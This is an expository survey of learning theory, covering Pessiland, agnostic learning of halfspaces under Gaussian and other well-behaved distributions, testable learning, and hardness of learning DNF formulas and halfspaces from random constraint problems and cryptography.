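Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, identify a learning problem whose difficulty determines whether Pessiland exists. The learner receives examples from an unknown source and must estimate the length of the shortest program that labels nearly all of them correctly. To succeed within a factor σ, it must distinguish sources for which some program of length s is almost always right from sources for which no program of length up to σs does noticeably better than guessing.

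The factor that matters depends on a number ℓ, which measures how many bits of outside help a sampler needs for each draw. If the inputs are uniform and a completely random function labels them, one bit of help per draw is enough to supply the label, so ℓ = 1, although a description of the whole function would need about 2ⁿ bits. For large ℓ, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that:

- NP is hard on average if and only if estimating the length within a factor of ℓ^(1−o(1)) is hard on average.
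- One-way functions exist if and only if estimating it within a factor of Cℓ is hard on average, for some constant C.

"Hard on average" here means that some efficient program randomly draws sources for which the problem is hard. Estimation within the smaller factor is also NP-hard in the worst case, and the reduction that proves this produces a distribution over sources on which the problem is as hard as any NP problem is on average. The NP-hardness proof therefore shows that this learning problem is hard on randomly drawn sources, but only if we also assume that NP is hard on average.

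Pessiland exists if and only if the problem is hard within the smaller factor and easy within the larger one. Hirahara and Nanashima take the narrow gap between the two factors as a sign that Pessiland is very unlikely, but they are more cautious about how soon anyone will prove that it doesn't exist. Their hardness result comes from a problem about satisfying many logical formulas with a low-weight assignment. NP-hardness for that problem cannot extend to the larger factor unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, so closing the gap will take a new idea.

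### Five learning scenarios

Goldberg and colleagues arrange five kinds of efficient learning between Heuristica and Pessiland, and call them "learning paradises" because each would be far more powerful than any algorithm known today. In all five, an efficient source generates the data, and the algorithm must handle any source or circuit of polynomial size.

| Scenario | What a fast algorithm can do |
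|---|---|
| I. Extrapolation | Continue a sequence from an unknown program, with nearly the right probabilities for the next block |
| II. Distribution learning | Turn independent draws from an unknown distribution into a sampler for nearly the same distribution |
| III. Agnostic learning | Predict labels almost as well as the best circuit of a given size |
| IV. PAC learning with queries | Learn any circuit of a given size, if it can also ask for the label of any input |
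| V. Heuristic learning | Do slightly better than guessing when an efficient program draws the target circuit |

Each scenario implies the next. An extrapolator that has seen enough independent draws from a distribution can sample from it, because the next block of draws has that same distribution. An agnostic learner is also a PAC learner when some circuit labels the data perfectly, and it does not need the queries. The step from IV to V is less direct, because a heuristic learner cannot make queries. A learner with queries would break every pseudorandom function, so one-way functions could not exist, and the 1993 theorem then gives a learner that needs only random examples.

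If NP is easy on average in the errorless sense, all five scenarios hold. If one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography requires, none of them holds, because an efficient algorithm that learned all polynomial-size circuits, even heuristically, would break pseudorandom functions. Goldberg and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the success of machine learning in practice, because practical algorithms are not guaranteed to learn unrestricted circuits efficiently. Smaller classes such as halfspaces may still be easy to learn.

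### When the learner has the source's code

Going from distribution learning to agnostic learning is complicated because a distribution learner produces a program that generates labelled examples, while prediction requires labelling a given input. Goldberg and colleagues study this problem as white-box learning, in which an agnostic learner has the sampler's complete code.

Prediction can be hard even when the data come from a fixed, efficient sampler whose code the learner has. Suppose the sampler picks random bits r and applies a one-way function g. The input is g(r), and the label is a bit of information about r that is hard to compute from g(r). Anyone with the code can generate as many labelled examples as they like, but no fast algorithm can predict the label of a new input much better than by guessing.

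If one-way functions of a certain kind don't exist, white-box learning is easy. To label an input x, the learner uses the inversion trick behind the 2008 barrier, refined to handle noisy labels. It must choose almost uniformly among all the settings of the sampler's random bits that produce x, repeat this many times and take a majority vote of the resulting labels. If the sampler gives x the label 1 70% of the time, a single attempt is right only 58% of the time, because the attempt and the true label vary independently. The majority vote is almost always 1, so it is right about 70% of the time, which is the best possible.

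Goldberg and colleagues show that a white-box learner can match the best possible predictor for every efficient source if and only if there are no auxiliary-input one-way functions. In this weaker kind of one-way function, which appeared in the 2008 barrier, a public string z selects the function, and the function has to be hard to invert only for some choices of z. It is still open whether the equivalence holds when the learner has to compete only with circuits of fixed polynomial size.

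## Algorithms that succeed on well-behaved distributions

Assumptions about the distribution of the inputs help more than assuming that the data source is efficient, because an efficient source can still produce datasets that are hard to fit. They also support algorithms whose guarantees do not depend on unproven conjectures. The main test case is fitting a halfspace to imperfect labels, which is NP-hard on arbitrary data even to 51% accuracy. When the inputs are Gaussian, fast algorithms can predict almost as well as the best halfspace, whatever the labels are.

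### Two standards of accuracy

Suppose each input is a vector of n independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and each label is 1 or −1. An agnostic learner must reach error opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any halfspace. In *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006) describe this as a noise problem in which a halfspace labels all the inputs and an adversary then changes a fraction opt of the labels. Learning with this noise is much harder than learning with random label flips.

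A weaker standard allows error α·opt + ε for some α ≥ 1. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) defines it in general form. When α is a constant, researchers call this error O(opt). If α = 3 and opt is 1%, the bound is 3% + ε, which is often good enough, but if opt is 20%, the bound is 60% + ε, which is worse than guessing.

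### Polynomial regression

The algorithm of Kalai and colleagues reaches opt + ε by fitting a polynomial instead of a halfspace:

1. Replace each input by the list of all products of its coordinates up to degree k. For two coordinates and degree 2, the list is 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂².
2. Find the polynomial p of degree at most k with the lowest average value of |p(x) − y| on the examples. The unknowns are the coefficients of the products, and linear programming finds them.
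3. Try thresholds t between −1 and 1, and keep the one that gives the fewest mistakes. Predict 1 if p(x) ≥ t and −1 otherwise.

To see why this works, let f be the best halfspace, and suppose some polynomial q of degree k approximates it, so that |q(x) − f(x)| is at most ε on average. When the label y disagrees with f(x), the two differ by 2, so |f(x) − y| averages 2·opt. The average of |q(x) − y| is therefore at most 2·opt + ε, and the regression finds a polynomial p that does at least as well, apart from sampling error.

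If we choose t uniformly at random between −1 and 1, an example with label 1 gets the wrong prediction only when t is above p(x), which has probability at most |p(x) − 1|/2. The same reasoning applies to label −1. So the expected error with a random threshold is at most half the average of |p(x) − y|, which is opt + ε/2, and the best threshold does at least as well. With enough examples, sampling adds at most another ε/2.

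Least-squares regression is more familiar, but its guarantee is weaker. A wrong label adds 4 to the squared error, compared with 2 to the absolute error, and combining the polynomial's error with the label errors adds another factor of 2 to the bound. Kalai and colleagues get a bound of 8·opt + ε this way, which is no better than guessing once opt reaches 1/16.

### Why a low degree is enough

A halfspace depends on its input x only through w·x, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. If x is Gaussian, then w·x is a one-dimensional Gaussian, however large n is. The problem is therefore to approximate a step function by a polynomial in one variable, and the required degree depends on ε but not on n. No polynomial can match the jump exactly, and every non-constant polynomial grows without bound far from the origin. Both effects add little to the average error, because few Gaussian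 points lie very close to the jump or very far from the origin.

Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, give a short proof in two steps. First, they blur the halfspace f, replacing f(x) by the average of f over random points of the form

ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·Y

where Y is a fresh Gaussian vector and ρ is slightly below 1. The blurred function differs from f mainly near the boundary. The average difference is exactly twice the probability that x and its perturbed copy fall on opposite sides. For a boundary through the origin and ρ = 0.99, that probability is about 4.5%, so the average difference is 0.09.

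The second step is to split the blurred function into components by degree, using Hermite polynomials, which are the natural building blocks for Gaussian inputs. Blurring multiplies the component of degree j by ρ^j, so the high-degree components become very small. Dropping everything above degree k adds an error of at most ρ^(k+1), which is about 0.05 for ρ = 0.99 and k = 299. Including the error from blurring, a polynomial of degree 299 approximates the halfspace to within 0.14 on average, so regression with that degree has error at most opt + 0.07, plus sampling error.

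In general, the error of the first step is proportional to √(1 − ρ), so 1 − ρ must be about ε². The second step then needs a polynomial of degree about log(1/ε)/ε². A 2010 construction specific to halfspaces removes the logarithm, and no polynomial of asymptotically lower degree does as well. Kalai and colleagues had needed degree 1/ε⁴ because they bounded the squared difference and then converted that bound.

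The running time is n^(O(1/ε²)), which is polynomial in n for any fixed ε but quickly becomes impractical as ε shrinks. With 100 variables, there are about 4.6 million products of degree up to 4 and 47 trillion of degree up to 10. Large improvements are unlikely, because Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* that the method is essentially optimal among algorithms that use only estimated averages over the data. Assumptions about the hardness of lattice problems lead to similar limits.

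Besides Gaussian inputs, Kalai and colleagues covered uniform bit strings, the uniform distribution on a sphere, and all log-concave distributions (those whose density has a concave logarithm), which include the uniform distribution on any convex body. For bit strings, they observed that lowering the exponent to 1/ε^(2−β), for any β > 0, would give the fastest known algorithm for parity with noise.

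Polynomial regression solves the prediction problem but not ERM over halfspaces, because it outputs a thresholded polynomial, which need not be a halfspace. Its error is also not a measure of how well the best halfspace fits. Suppose the label is 1 when |x₁| is above 0.674 and −1 otherwise, so each label has probability one half. A polynomial of degree 2 classifies every input correctly, but the best halfspace has error 25% because it can cut off only one of the two tails.

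### Richer boundaries and average sensitivity

The blurring argument depends only on the probability that a small perturbation moves an input across the boundary, so it also applies to other classes. Pesenti and colleagues show that for threshold functions of degree k under a Gaussian, polynomials of degree about k²/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, are enough. Fitting these threshold functions to arbitrary data is NP-hard, even when one of them fits nearly perfectly. But on Gaussian inputs, the regression predicts as well as the best of them and runs in polynomial time for fixed k and ε.

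For bit strings, the corresponding quantity is average sensitivity, the expected number of bits in a random input that would change the output if flipped individually. The majority vote of n = 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, close to √n. Their parity has an average sensitivity of 101, because every flip changes it. Functions with low average sensitivity have good low-degree approximations, which parities lack.

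Servedio, Tan and colleagues (2010) proved the first non-trivial bounds on the average sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions of any fixed degree, and used them to show that the regression algorithm learns these functions agnostically in polynomial time. Gotsman and Linial had conjectured which function of each degree k has the highest average sensitivity, with a value of order k√n. Kane's *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture* (2012) showed that √n is right for each fixed k, up to powers of log n and a constant that grows very fast with k. The exact conjecture is false, according to *On Graphs and the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture for d = 2* (2017).

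The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a family of papers on this quantity. A sharper bound would make little difference for Gaussian inputs, because the degree k²/ε² already nearly matches the lower bound. For bit strings, a bound of order k√n would give about the same exponent as in the Gaussian case, instead of one that grows exponentially with k. The learner would still run in polynomial time only when k and ε are both fixed, and it would still only make predictions.

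### Getting a halfspace back

Kontonis, Tzamos, Zarifis and colleagues (2021) gave the first proper learner for Gaussian inputs with a running time of the same kind as polynomial regression. They use the polynomial to find out which directions matter, and then discard it:

1. Fit a low-degree polynomial P to the labels.
2. Compute the gradient of P, the direction in which it rises fastest, at typical inputs. Find the few directions along which the gradient is large on average.
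3. List halfspaces whose normal vectors are combinations of these directions, spaced finely enough that one of them is nearly optimal. Return the one with the fewest mistakes on fresh examples.

If P depends on the input only through w·x, its gradient always points along w, so the second step finds w exactly. With arbitrary labels, P may vary in other directions, so the algorithm has to keep several directions. In the example with |x₁|, the gradient points along x₁, and searching along that direction finds a halfspace with error close to 25%.

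The third step is ERM by exhaustive search, but over a list whose length depends only on ε once the directions are known. Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, reduced the running time from n^(O(1/ε⁴)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε⁶)) to

n^(O(1/ε²)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε^2.5))

The older algorithm minimises squared error, which requires a polynomial of degree 1/ε⁴. Tikhonov and Vasilyan use the logistic loss, which grows more slowly for badly wrong predictions, so degree 1/ε² is enough. They also penalise polynomials that vary in many directions at once, which keeps the final search small.

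A proper agnostic learner also approximately solves average-case ERM, so random data make halfspaces easier to fit. For any fixed ε and a large enough sample of Gaussian inputs, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a halfspace whose empirical risk is within ε of the minimum.

Tikhonov and Vasilyan's method also works for any Boolean combination of K halfspaces. The only earlier proper algorithm for this class was a search that takes time exponential in n. For example, with the intersection of two halfspaces, fitting and prediction both take polynomial time on Gaussian inputs when ε is fixed.

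*Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives a proper learner for uniform bit strings that uses only random examples. Its running time is that of polynomial regression plus a term that depends only on ε. If the learner can also query the label of any input, the time falls to poly(n) + 2^(poly(1/ε)), so the exponent of n no longer grows as ε shrinks. Such queries are rarely possible when the dataset already exists.

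### Polynomial time at the cost of a constant factor

Accepting error O(opt) removes the large exponent even without queries. The simplest such algorithm averages the vectors y·x over the examples and uses the result as the normal vector of a halfspace through the origin.

If a halfspace with normal w labels every input, the average is about 0.8·w. An adversary who changes 1% of the labels can shift the average by at most about 0.058, by choosing inputs far out in one direction, and this tilts the boundary by at most 4.2 degrees. Two halfspaces at that angle disagree on 2.3% of inputs, so the learner's error is at most about 3.3%. With 0.1% of the labels changed, the same calculation gives 0.38%. The ratio of the error bound to opt rises from 3.3 to 3.8, and it keeps growing slowly as opt shrinks. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound of order opt·√log(1/opt) + ε for a similar algorithm with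 inputs on a sphere.

Inputs far out in one direction cause the damage, because changing a single label there moves the average a long way. In 2014 Awasthi, Balcan and Long replaced the growing ratio with a constant by using localisation, in which the learner repeatedly refits the halfspace to inputs near its current boundary. According to Huang and Juba, polynomial-time algorithms now reach O(opt) error for halfspaces with boundaries through the origin under every log-concave distribution, and for all halfspaces when the inputs are Gaussian.

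*A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) combines localisation with polynomial regression to achieve error (1 + μ)·opt + ε on the sphere, for any constant μ > 0. The exponent of n in the running time depends on μ but not on ε. Kontonis and colleagues later gave a proper version for Gaussian inputs and boundaries through the origin.

| Method, for Gaussian or similar inputs | Error | Running time | What it solves |
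|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | opt + ε | n^(O(1/ε²)) | Prediction |
| Tikhonov and Vasilyan | opt + ε | n^(O(1/ε²)), plus a term in ε alone | Prediction and approximate ERM |
| Localised fitting | O(opt) + ε | Polynomial in n and 1/ε | Prediction and ERM, both up to a constant factor |
| Daniely | (1 + μ)·opt + ε | Polynomial in n and 1/ε for each fixed μ | Prediction |

Even the constant-factor algorithms solve a problem that is NP-hard on arbitrary data. If some halfspace correctly classifies all but a small enough fraction of the examples, they find one that correctly classifies nearly all of them.

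### Small random perturbations

Real inputs are rarely exactly Gaussian or uniform. Smoothed analysis makes the milder assumption that an adversary chooses the problem and a small random perturbation then changes it. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if it is fast on most perturbed versions of every problem. Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice.

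Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng applied smoothed analysis to learning in *Learning and Smoothed Analysis* (2009). Their inputs are strings of independent bits. An adversary sets the probability that each bit is 1, bounded away from 0 and 1, and a random perturbation then shifts each probability slightly. For most perturbations, their algorithms learn DNF formulas in the realisable case, and decision trees in the agnostic case, in polynomial time from random examples. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms for these problems needed labels for inputs that the algorithm chose.

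Parities illustrate why a small shift away from the uniform distribution can help. If three bits are exactly uniform, their parity is independent of each bit alone, so a learner that checks variables one at a time finds no evidence of which three matter. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.45, the covariance between the parity and each of its bits, with values written as 1 and −1, is about 0.01. Tens of thousands of examples are enough to detect that. For a parity of k bits, the covariance is about 0.1^(k−1), and polynomially many examples are still enough to detect it when k is about log n. For k near n, the covariance is exponentially small, so the shift does not make long noisy parities easy to learn.

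For real-valued inputs, *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the benchmark instead of the data. The learner has to do nearly as well as the best classifier would if Gaussian noise moved each input slightly before classification. The paper gives efficient learners for halfspaces, and for other classes whose boundaries have limited area and depend on few directions, without assuming that the inputs are Gaussian.

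This change weakens the NP-hardness construction based on independent sets. With 100 vertices, many of the examples lie 0.05 from the boundary of the halfspace that encodes an independent set. Noise of size 0.1 in each coordinate would put about 31% of those examples on the wrong side. The learner no longer has to compete with a halfspace that depends on placing examples so precisely. The result is about prediction and does not solve ERM in the original sense, because the best halfspace on the unperturbed data may be much better than the benchmark.

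### Lifting learners from simple distributions

Another way to relax the assumption is to divide a complicated distribution into simple parts. Suppose the first bit of an email's description records whether the sender is known. If that bit is 1, the other bits are uniform. If it is 0, ten particular bits are always 0 and the rest are uniform. The whole distribution is far from uniform, but a learner designed for uniform inputs can find a hypothesis for each part separately. The combined predictor uses the first bit to select which hypothesis to apply. If each hypothesis has error at most ε on its own part, the combined predictor has error at most ε on the whole distribution.

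Blanc, Lange and colleagues turned this into a general method in *Lifting Uniform Learners via Distributional Decomposition* (2023). It applies when a decision tree of depth d can compute the probability of each input, so that the distribution is uniform on each set of inputs that reach the same leaf. If the original learner needs m examples, the lifted one takes time polynomial in n and (md)^d. The algorithm first has to find the tree. It can do this from random examples if the distribution is monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 never makes an input less likely. Otherwise it must be able to request random examples with chosen bits fixed to chosen values.

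*A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. It proves that no algorithm can efficiently learn the decomposition from random examples alone, and gives a method that does not need to learn it. The method can start from a learner for any family of distributions, and its efficiency depends on how many members of the family must be mixed to produce the target distribution. It also preserves the original learner's tolerance to wrong labels.

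Lifting does not contradict the NP-hardness results. In the dataset built from a graph with 100 vertices, each example is a single point, and a tree must check all 100 bits to isolate it. That makes d = 100, so the factor (md)^d is at least 10^200. Lifting also generally gives only a way to predict labels, not a 3-term formula. Even if the original learner is proper, a tree with a different 3-term formula at each leaf is usually not a 3-term formula itself.

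### Testing the assumption

A learner designed for Gaussian inputs has no guarantee if the inputs are not Gaussian, and its user may have no way of knowing whether they are. Measuring the predictor's error on held-out data is only a partial check. The user might learn that the error is 30%, but not whether some halfspace has an error of 5%.

Testing the whole distribution is too expensive. No finite number of draws can establish that a distribution is close to Gaussian in total variation distance, the standard measure, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For uniform bit strings, the number of draws is about 2^(n/2)/ε², which is already over 10¹⁵ for n = 100. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed testing only what the learner needs. Their model, now called testable learning,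 pairs a tester with a learner and makes two requirements:

- If the inputs really have the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with high probability.
- For every distribution of inputs and labels, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's error exceeds opt + ε.

For halfspaces and Gaussian inputs, the tester compares the low-degree moments of the data with those of a Gaussian. Moments are averages of products such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁⁴, whose Gaussian values are 1, 0 and 3. If the coordinates were random signs, 1 or −1, the average of x₁² would be right but that of x₁⁴ would be 1, so a test that included fourth moments would reject them. (The tester and learner first discard inputs with very large coordinates, because otherwise the moments might not even be finite.)

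The test ensures that low-degree polynomials approximate every halfspace well on the inputs, even if the inputs are not Gaussian. This is enough for polynomial regression to work. The existing proofs based on Hermite polynomials do not apply here because they require exactly Gaussian inputs, so Rubinfeld and Vasilyan adapted a direct construction of the approximating polynomial. The hardest part was to show, from the moments alone, that few inputs can lie close to any given hyperplane, where the approximation is poor.

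Their tester and learner together take time n^(1/ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari soon reduced the exponent to about 1/ε², so testing adds little to the running time of regression. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) gives a version that runs in fully polynomial time, with the weaker error guarantee O(opt) + ε for Gaussian inputs. These guarantees apply only when the tester accepts. A rejection shows that the assumption is probably wrong, but the data may still be easy to learn by another method.

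Like ordinary regression, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's learner predicts labels but doesn't return a halfspace. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a version that does, in time n^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, plus a term that depends only on ε. However, this version must request labels for inputs it chooses. When it accepts, the user knows that the halfspace is nearly the best one, so it solves approximate ERM without requiring the user to trust the assumption about the inputs.

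Polynomial regression learns convex sets under a Gaussian in time exponential in about √n, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester and learner together need time exponential in n. The difficulty arises when the data source picks from a huge but finite collection of Gaussian points, each with a fixed random label. Until a point repeats, the data look exactly like fresh Gaussian inputs with random labels, which the tester must accept. But in high dimensions the points lie close to the surface of a sphere, and none is inside the convex hull of the others, even when their number is exponential in n. Some convex set therefore contains all the points with label 1 and none of the rest, so opt is 0, while the learner can only guess the labels of points it has not seen. Halfspaces avoid this problem because their VC dimension is only n + 1.

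## Hardness from random constraint problems and pseudorandomness

Fast algorithms can learn halfspaces from Gaussian data, but no fast algorithm is known for many richer classes. To show that none exists, a proof must rule out even learners that can output any program and see plenty of examples. Since the 2008 barrier result, few researchers expect to prove this from P ≠ NP, so researchers start from problems that seem hard on random instances. Some of their proofs use a natural input distribution, such as uniform bits, while others construct one that encodes the hard problem, so the results differ in how far they answer the objection that random data make fitting a model easier.

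### Functions that look random

Valiant gave the earliest result of this kind in 1984, observing that no fast learner can predict a target chosen at random from the pseudorandom functions that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had just constructed. Servedio explains that this holds even when the inputs are uniform and the learner can ask for the label of any input.

However, the argument applies to the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is far richer than the classes people usually want to learn. Later work proved hardness for simpler circuits. Naor and Reingold showed that if factoring certain products of two primes is hard, circuits of majority gates five layers deep can compute pseudorandom functions. Kharitonov assumed that factoring is even harder and showed that no learner for AND/OR/NOT circuits of some constant depth can be much faster than the best known one, which takes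 time n^(polylog n). Both results hold for uniform inputs.

### Decryption as a learning problem

Kearns and Valiant used public-key encryption to extend hardness results to simpler classes of functions. Anyone can encrypt a message, so an eavesdropper can produce unlimited labelled examples of decryption. The input is an encrypted random message, and the label is one bit of the original. A learner that predicted these labels for new inputs would break the encryption.

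In one version, encryption cubes the message modulo N, the product of two secret primes. With N = 5 × 11 = 55, the message 7 becomes 343, which is 13 modulo 55. Decryption raises 13 to a secret power, here 27. The standard method squares repeatedly, and this long chain of steps seems to need a deep circuit. Kearns and Valiant moved the squaring into the input, so the learner receives the list

13, 4, 16, 36, 31

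which contains 13, 13², 13⁴, 13⁸ and 13¹⁶ modulo 55. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the target function only has to multiply 13, 4, 36 and 31 modulo 55, which gives 7. The eavesdropper can compute the list without the secret, so the longer input makes learning no easier.

A Boolean formula of polynomial size can do the multiplication. So if cube roots modulo N are hard to compute on average, no fast algorithm, proper or improper, can learn Boolean formulas. Kearns and Valiant proved the same for finite automata, which read an input one symbol at a time and store only their current state, one of a limited number.

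This proof constructs its own input distribution. The first number in the list is random but determines all the others, so a list of independent random numbers would almost never have this form. The distribution can still be sampled efficiently, because one short program can choose the primes and generate the examples. Requiring samplable data therefore does not remove this kind of hardness, but requiring uniform data might.

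### Learners cannot fit random labels

These methods did not show that DNF formulas are hard to learn. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz found a more flexible approach in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*. An improper learner can sometimes fit a dataset that no hypothesis in the class fits, but no learner can fit a long list of random labels after seeing only a small part of it.

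Suppose a learner draws 1,000 examples from a list of 200,000 inputs labeled by coin flips, and also uses 1,000 random bits of its own. If the list of inputs is fixed, 19 bits describe each draw, 18 for its place in the list and one for its label. The learner's output therefore depends on at most 20,000 bits, so it has at most 2^20,000 possible hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a probability below 2^(−25,000) of getting at least 75% of the labels right. The probability that at least one of them does so is therefore below 2^(−5,000), whatever form the hypotheses take.

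When a learner trains on examples drawn from a list, its error on the whole list will be low if some hypothesis in the class fits the list, and high if the labels are random. If no fast algorithm can distinguish these two cases, the class has no fast learner of any kind.

Lists that are hard to distinguish can come from random constraint problems. In random k-SAT, each constraint is a clause, an "or" of k literals chosen at random. With 1,000 variables and 6,000 random clauses of three literals, the chance that some assignment satisfies every clause is below 2^(−155). Certifying that a particular formula is unsatisfiable seems much harder. A refutation algorithm must output "unsatisfiable" on most random formulas, but never on a satisfiable one. Feige conjectured in 2002 that no fast algorithm can refute random 3-SAT when the number of clauses is a large constant times the number of variables.

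Constraints become a learning problem if we treat each constraint as an input and the unknown assignment as the target function. The label indicates whether the assignment satisfies the constraint.

### The assumption that failed

The 2014 paper did not use ordinary clauses. It assumed that refutation is hard for a broad family of constraint types, even with n^d constraints for any fixed d, provided that the constraints are complex enough. On this assumption, no fast learner exists for any of these tasks:

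- learning DNF formulas whose number of terms grows with n, however slowly
- learning intersections of a growing number of halfspaces
- learning halfspaces with imperfect labels to error α·opt + ε, for any constant α

The first result would be nearly the best possible, because fast improper learners exist for any fixed number of terms. As evidence, the paper proved that these random problems need exponentially long refutations in resolution, the proof system that many SAT solvers are based on.

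*How to refute a random CSP* (Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer, 2015) showed that the assumption is false. Its algorithm exploits how random a constraint's satisfying patterns can look. For example, the constraint that x + y + z is odd is satisfied by 100, 010, 001 and 111. If one of these four patterns is chosen at random, any two of its bits are uniform, but all three together are not.

With about n^(t/2) random constraints, the algorithm can certify that the values in any t positions of the constraints are close to uniform under every assignment. If no distribution over satisfying patterns is close to uniform on every set of t positions, then no assignment satisfies every constraint, and the algorithm has refuted the formula. For the odd-sum constraint, t is 3, so about n^1.5 constraints are enough.

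The constraint types behind the DNF and halfspace results both fail this condition at t = 4. About n² constraints are therefore enough for refutation, however complex the constraints are, but the proofs needed refutation to stay hard when the number of constraints is any fixed power of n. The lower bounds for resolution were correct, but they covered only one method of refutation. This removed the evidence that the learning problems were hard, without showing that they were easy.

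### DNF formulas from random k-SAT

The new algorithm is less effective on ordinary clauses. An "or" of k literals is true whenever an odd number of them are true, and if a pattern with an odd number of 1s is chosen at random, any k − 1 of its bits are uniformly distributed. The algorithm therefore needs about n^(k/2) clauses, a number that grows with k. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, assumed only that for every d there is some k for which no fast algorithm refutes random k-SAT with n^d clauses. Allen and colleagues considered this assumption quite plausible.

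Vadhan (2017), in *On Learning versus Refutation*, gives a short version of the reduction. For k = 5 and 10,000 examples, build each example by flipping a coin:

- On heads, the input is the next 340 unused clauses of the formula, and the label is 1.
- On tails, the input is 340 new random clauses, and the label is 0.

If the formula is random, both kinds of group have the same distribution, so the labels are coin flips. If some assignment satisfies the formula, it satisfies every group with label 1. The same assignment satisfies a new random group with probability (31/32)^340, or about 1 in 49,000, so it has about a 90% chance of violating all of the roughly 5,000 new groups. In that case, the rule "this assignment satisfies the group" fits every label.

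Once the labels are swapped, a DNF formula can express this rule. An assignment violates a group if it makes every literal in at least one clause false, so the formula needs one term per clause. For each literal and each position in the group, the input has a bit that is 1 if the literal is absent from that position. Suppose the assignment sets x to 1 and y to 0, which makes "x" and "not y" true. It violates a clause over these variables exactly when neither literal appears in the clause, which a conjunction of absence bits can check.

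The number of terms is about 2^k times the logarithm of the number of examples, which grows like log n for fixed k. Under the k-SAT assumption, therefore, no fast algorithm can learn DNF formulas if the number of terms may grow faster than log n. The same holds for intersections of that many halfspaces, for automata, and for conjunctions and halfspaces when the labels are imperfect.

In all of these results, the proof constructs the inputs. Every valid input has exactly one 0 among the bits for each position, which is extremely unlikely in a uniformly random string. Each term also checks many bits, so a learner could drop it on uniform data.

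The hard datasets may also be hard to find. A refutation algorithm must be correct on every satisfiable formula, so the assumption does not imply that an efficient program can generate the formulas on which a learner fails. These formulas can also differ from learner to learner. The 2014 paper describes this as an advantage over cryptography, which needs one distribution that is hard for every algorithm. Letting the formulas depend on the learner makes hardness easier to prove, but it weakens the conclusion for anyone whose data come from one particular source.

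Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz also claim that parities are hard to learn on uniform inputs when labels can be wrong in arbitrary ways. They use a reduction by Feldman and colleagues from learning DNF formulas on uniform inputs, but the k-SAT theorem does not show that problem to be hard. The conjecture that learning parity with noise is hard gives better support because it directly implies the claim.

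### Halfspaces from random k-XOR

The k-SAT assumption did not recover the third result, on learning halfspaces to within a constant factor. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) recovered it from random k-XOR, in which each constraint requires the sum of k literals to be odd. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, Gaussian elimination finds it. The assumption is that, given n^(c·√k·log k) constraints for some constant c, no fast algorithm can distinguish random constraints from a set in which some assignment satisfies all but a small constant fraction. The best known algorithms need about n^(k/2) constraints.

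The conclusion is even stronger than the one that was lost. For any constants η > 0 and c, no fast learner can guarantee an error below 1/2 − 1/n^c, even if some halfspace has error η. For example, when n is large, no fast learner can guarantee 50.1% accuracy even if some halfspace classifies 99.9% of the examples correctly. The NP-hardness theorems for halfspaces reach a similar conclusion, but only for learners that output a halfspace.

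The proof builds the inputs here too, as strings that encode constraints. On Gaussian inputs, polynomial-time algorithms achieve error O(opt) + ε, so well-behaved data make halfspaces much easier to learn.

The evidence for both repaired assumptions is better than it was for the original. The sum-of-squares method is a powerful family of algorithms that includes the refutation algorithm of Allen and colleagues. Lower bounds show that these algorithms need more than polynomial time to refute random k-SAT and k-XOR instances with noticeably fewer than n^(k/2) constraints.

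The SAT algorithms of October 2026 take far more than polynomial time, so they do not contradict the k-SAT assumption. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (September 2026) relies on a version of this assumption in which random k-SAT is hard even for refutation algorithms that can consult an all-powerful but untrusted prover. Under that assumption, learning DNF formulas is also hard for algorithms that can consult such a prover.

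### Learning and refutation are equivalent

Vadhan proved that a learning algorithm yields a refutation algorithm, and vice versa. The refutation problem concerns a system of equations qᵢ(x) = bᵢ, in which an adversary chooses the functions qᵢ and each bᵢ is a coin flip. A refuter must usually distinguish such a system from one that has a solution. Each qᵢ corresponds to an input of the learning problem, and x to the unknown target.

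A learner that needs m examples can be used to refute a system of 10m equations. The refutation algorithm gives the learner m randomly chosen equations as labelled examples, then has it predict the right-hand side of an equation drawn at random from all 10m. If the system has a solution, the learner is right with probability at least 2/3. If the right-hand sides are random, the learner can beat guessing only on equations it has already seen, which come up at most 10% of the time, so it is right with probability at most 0.6. Repeating the test reliably distinguishes the two cases.

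In the other direction, the label-replacement argument used for Pessiland turns a refuter that uses m equations into a predictor that is right with probability 1/2 + 1/(6m). Boosting then makes the predictor accurate.

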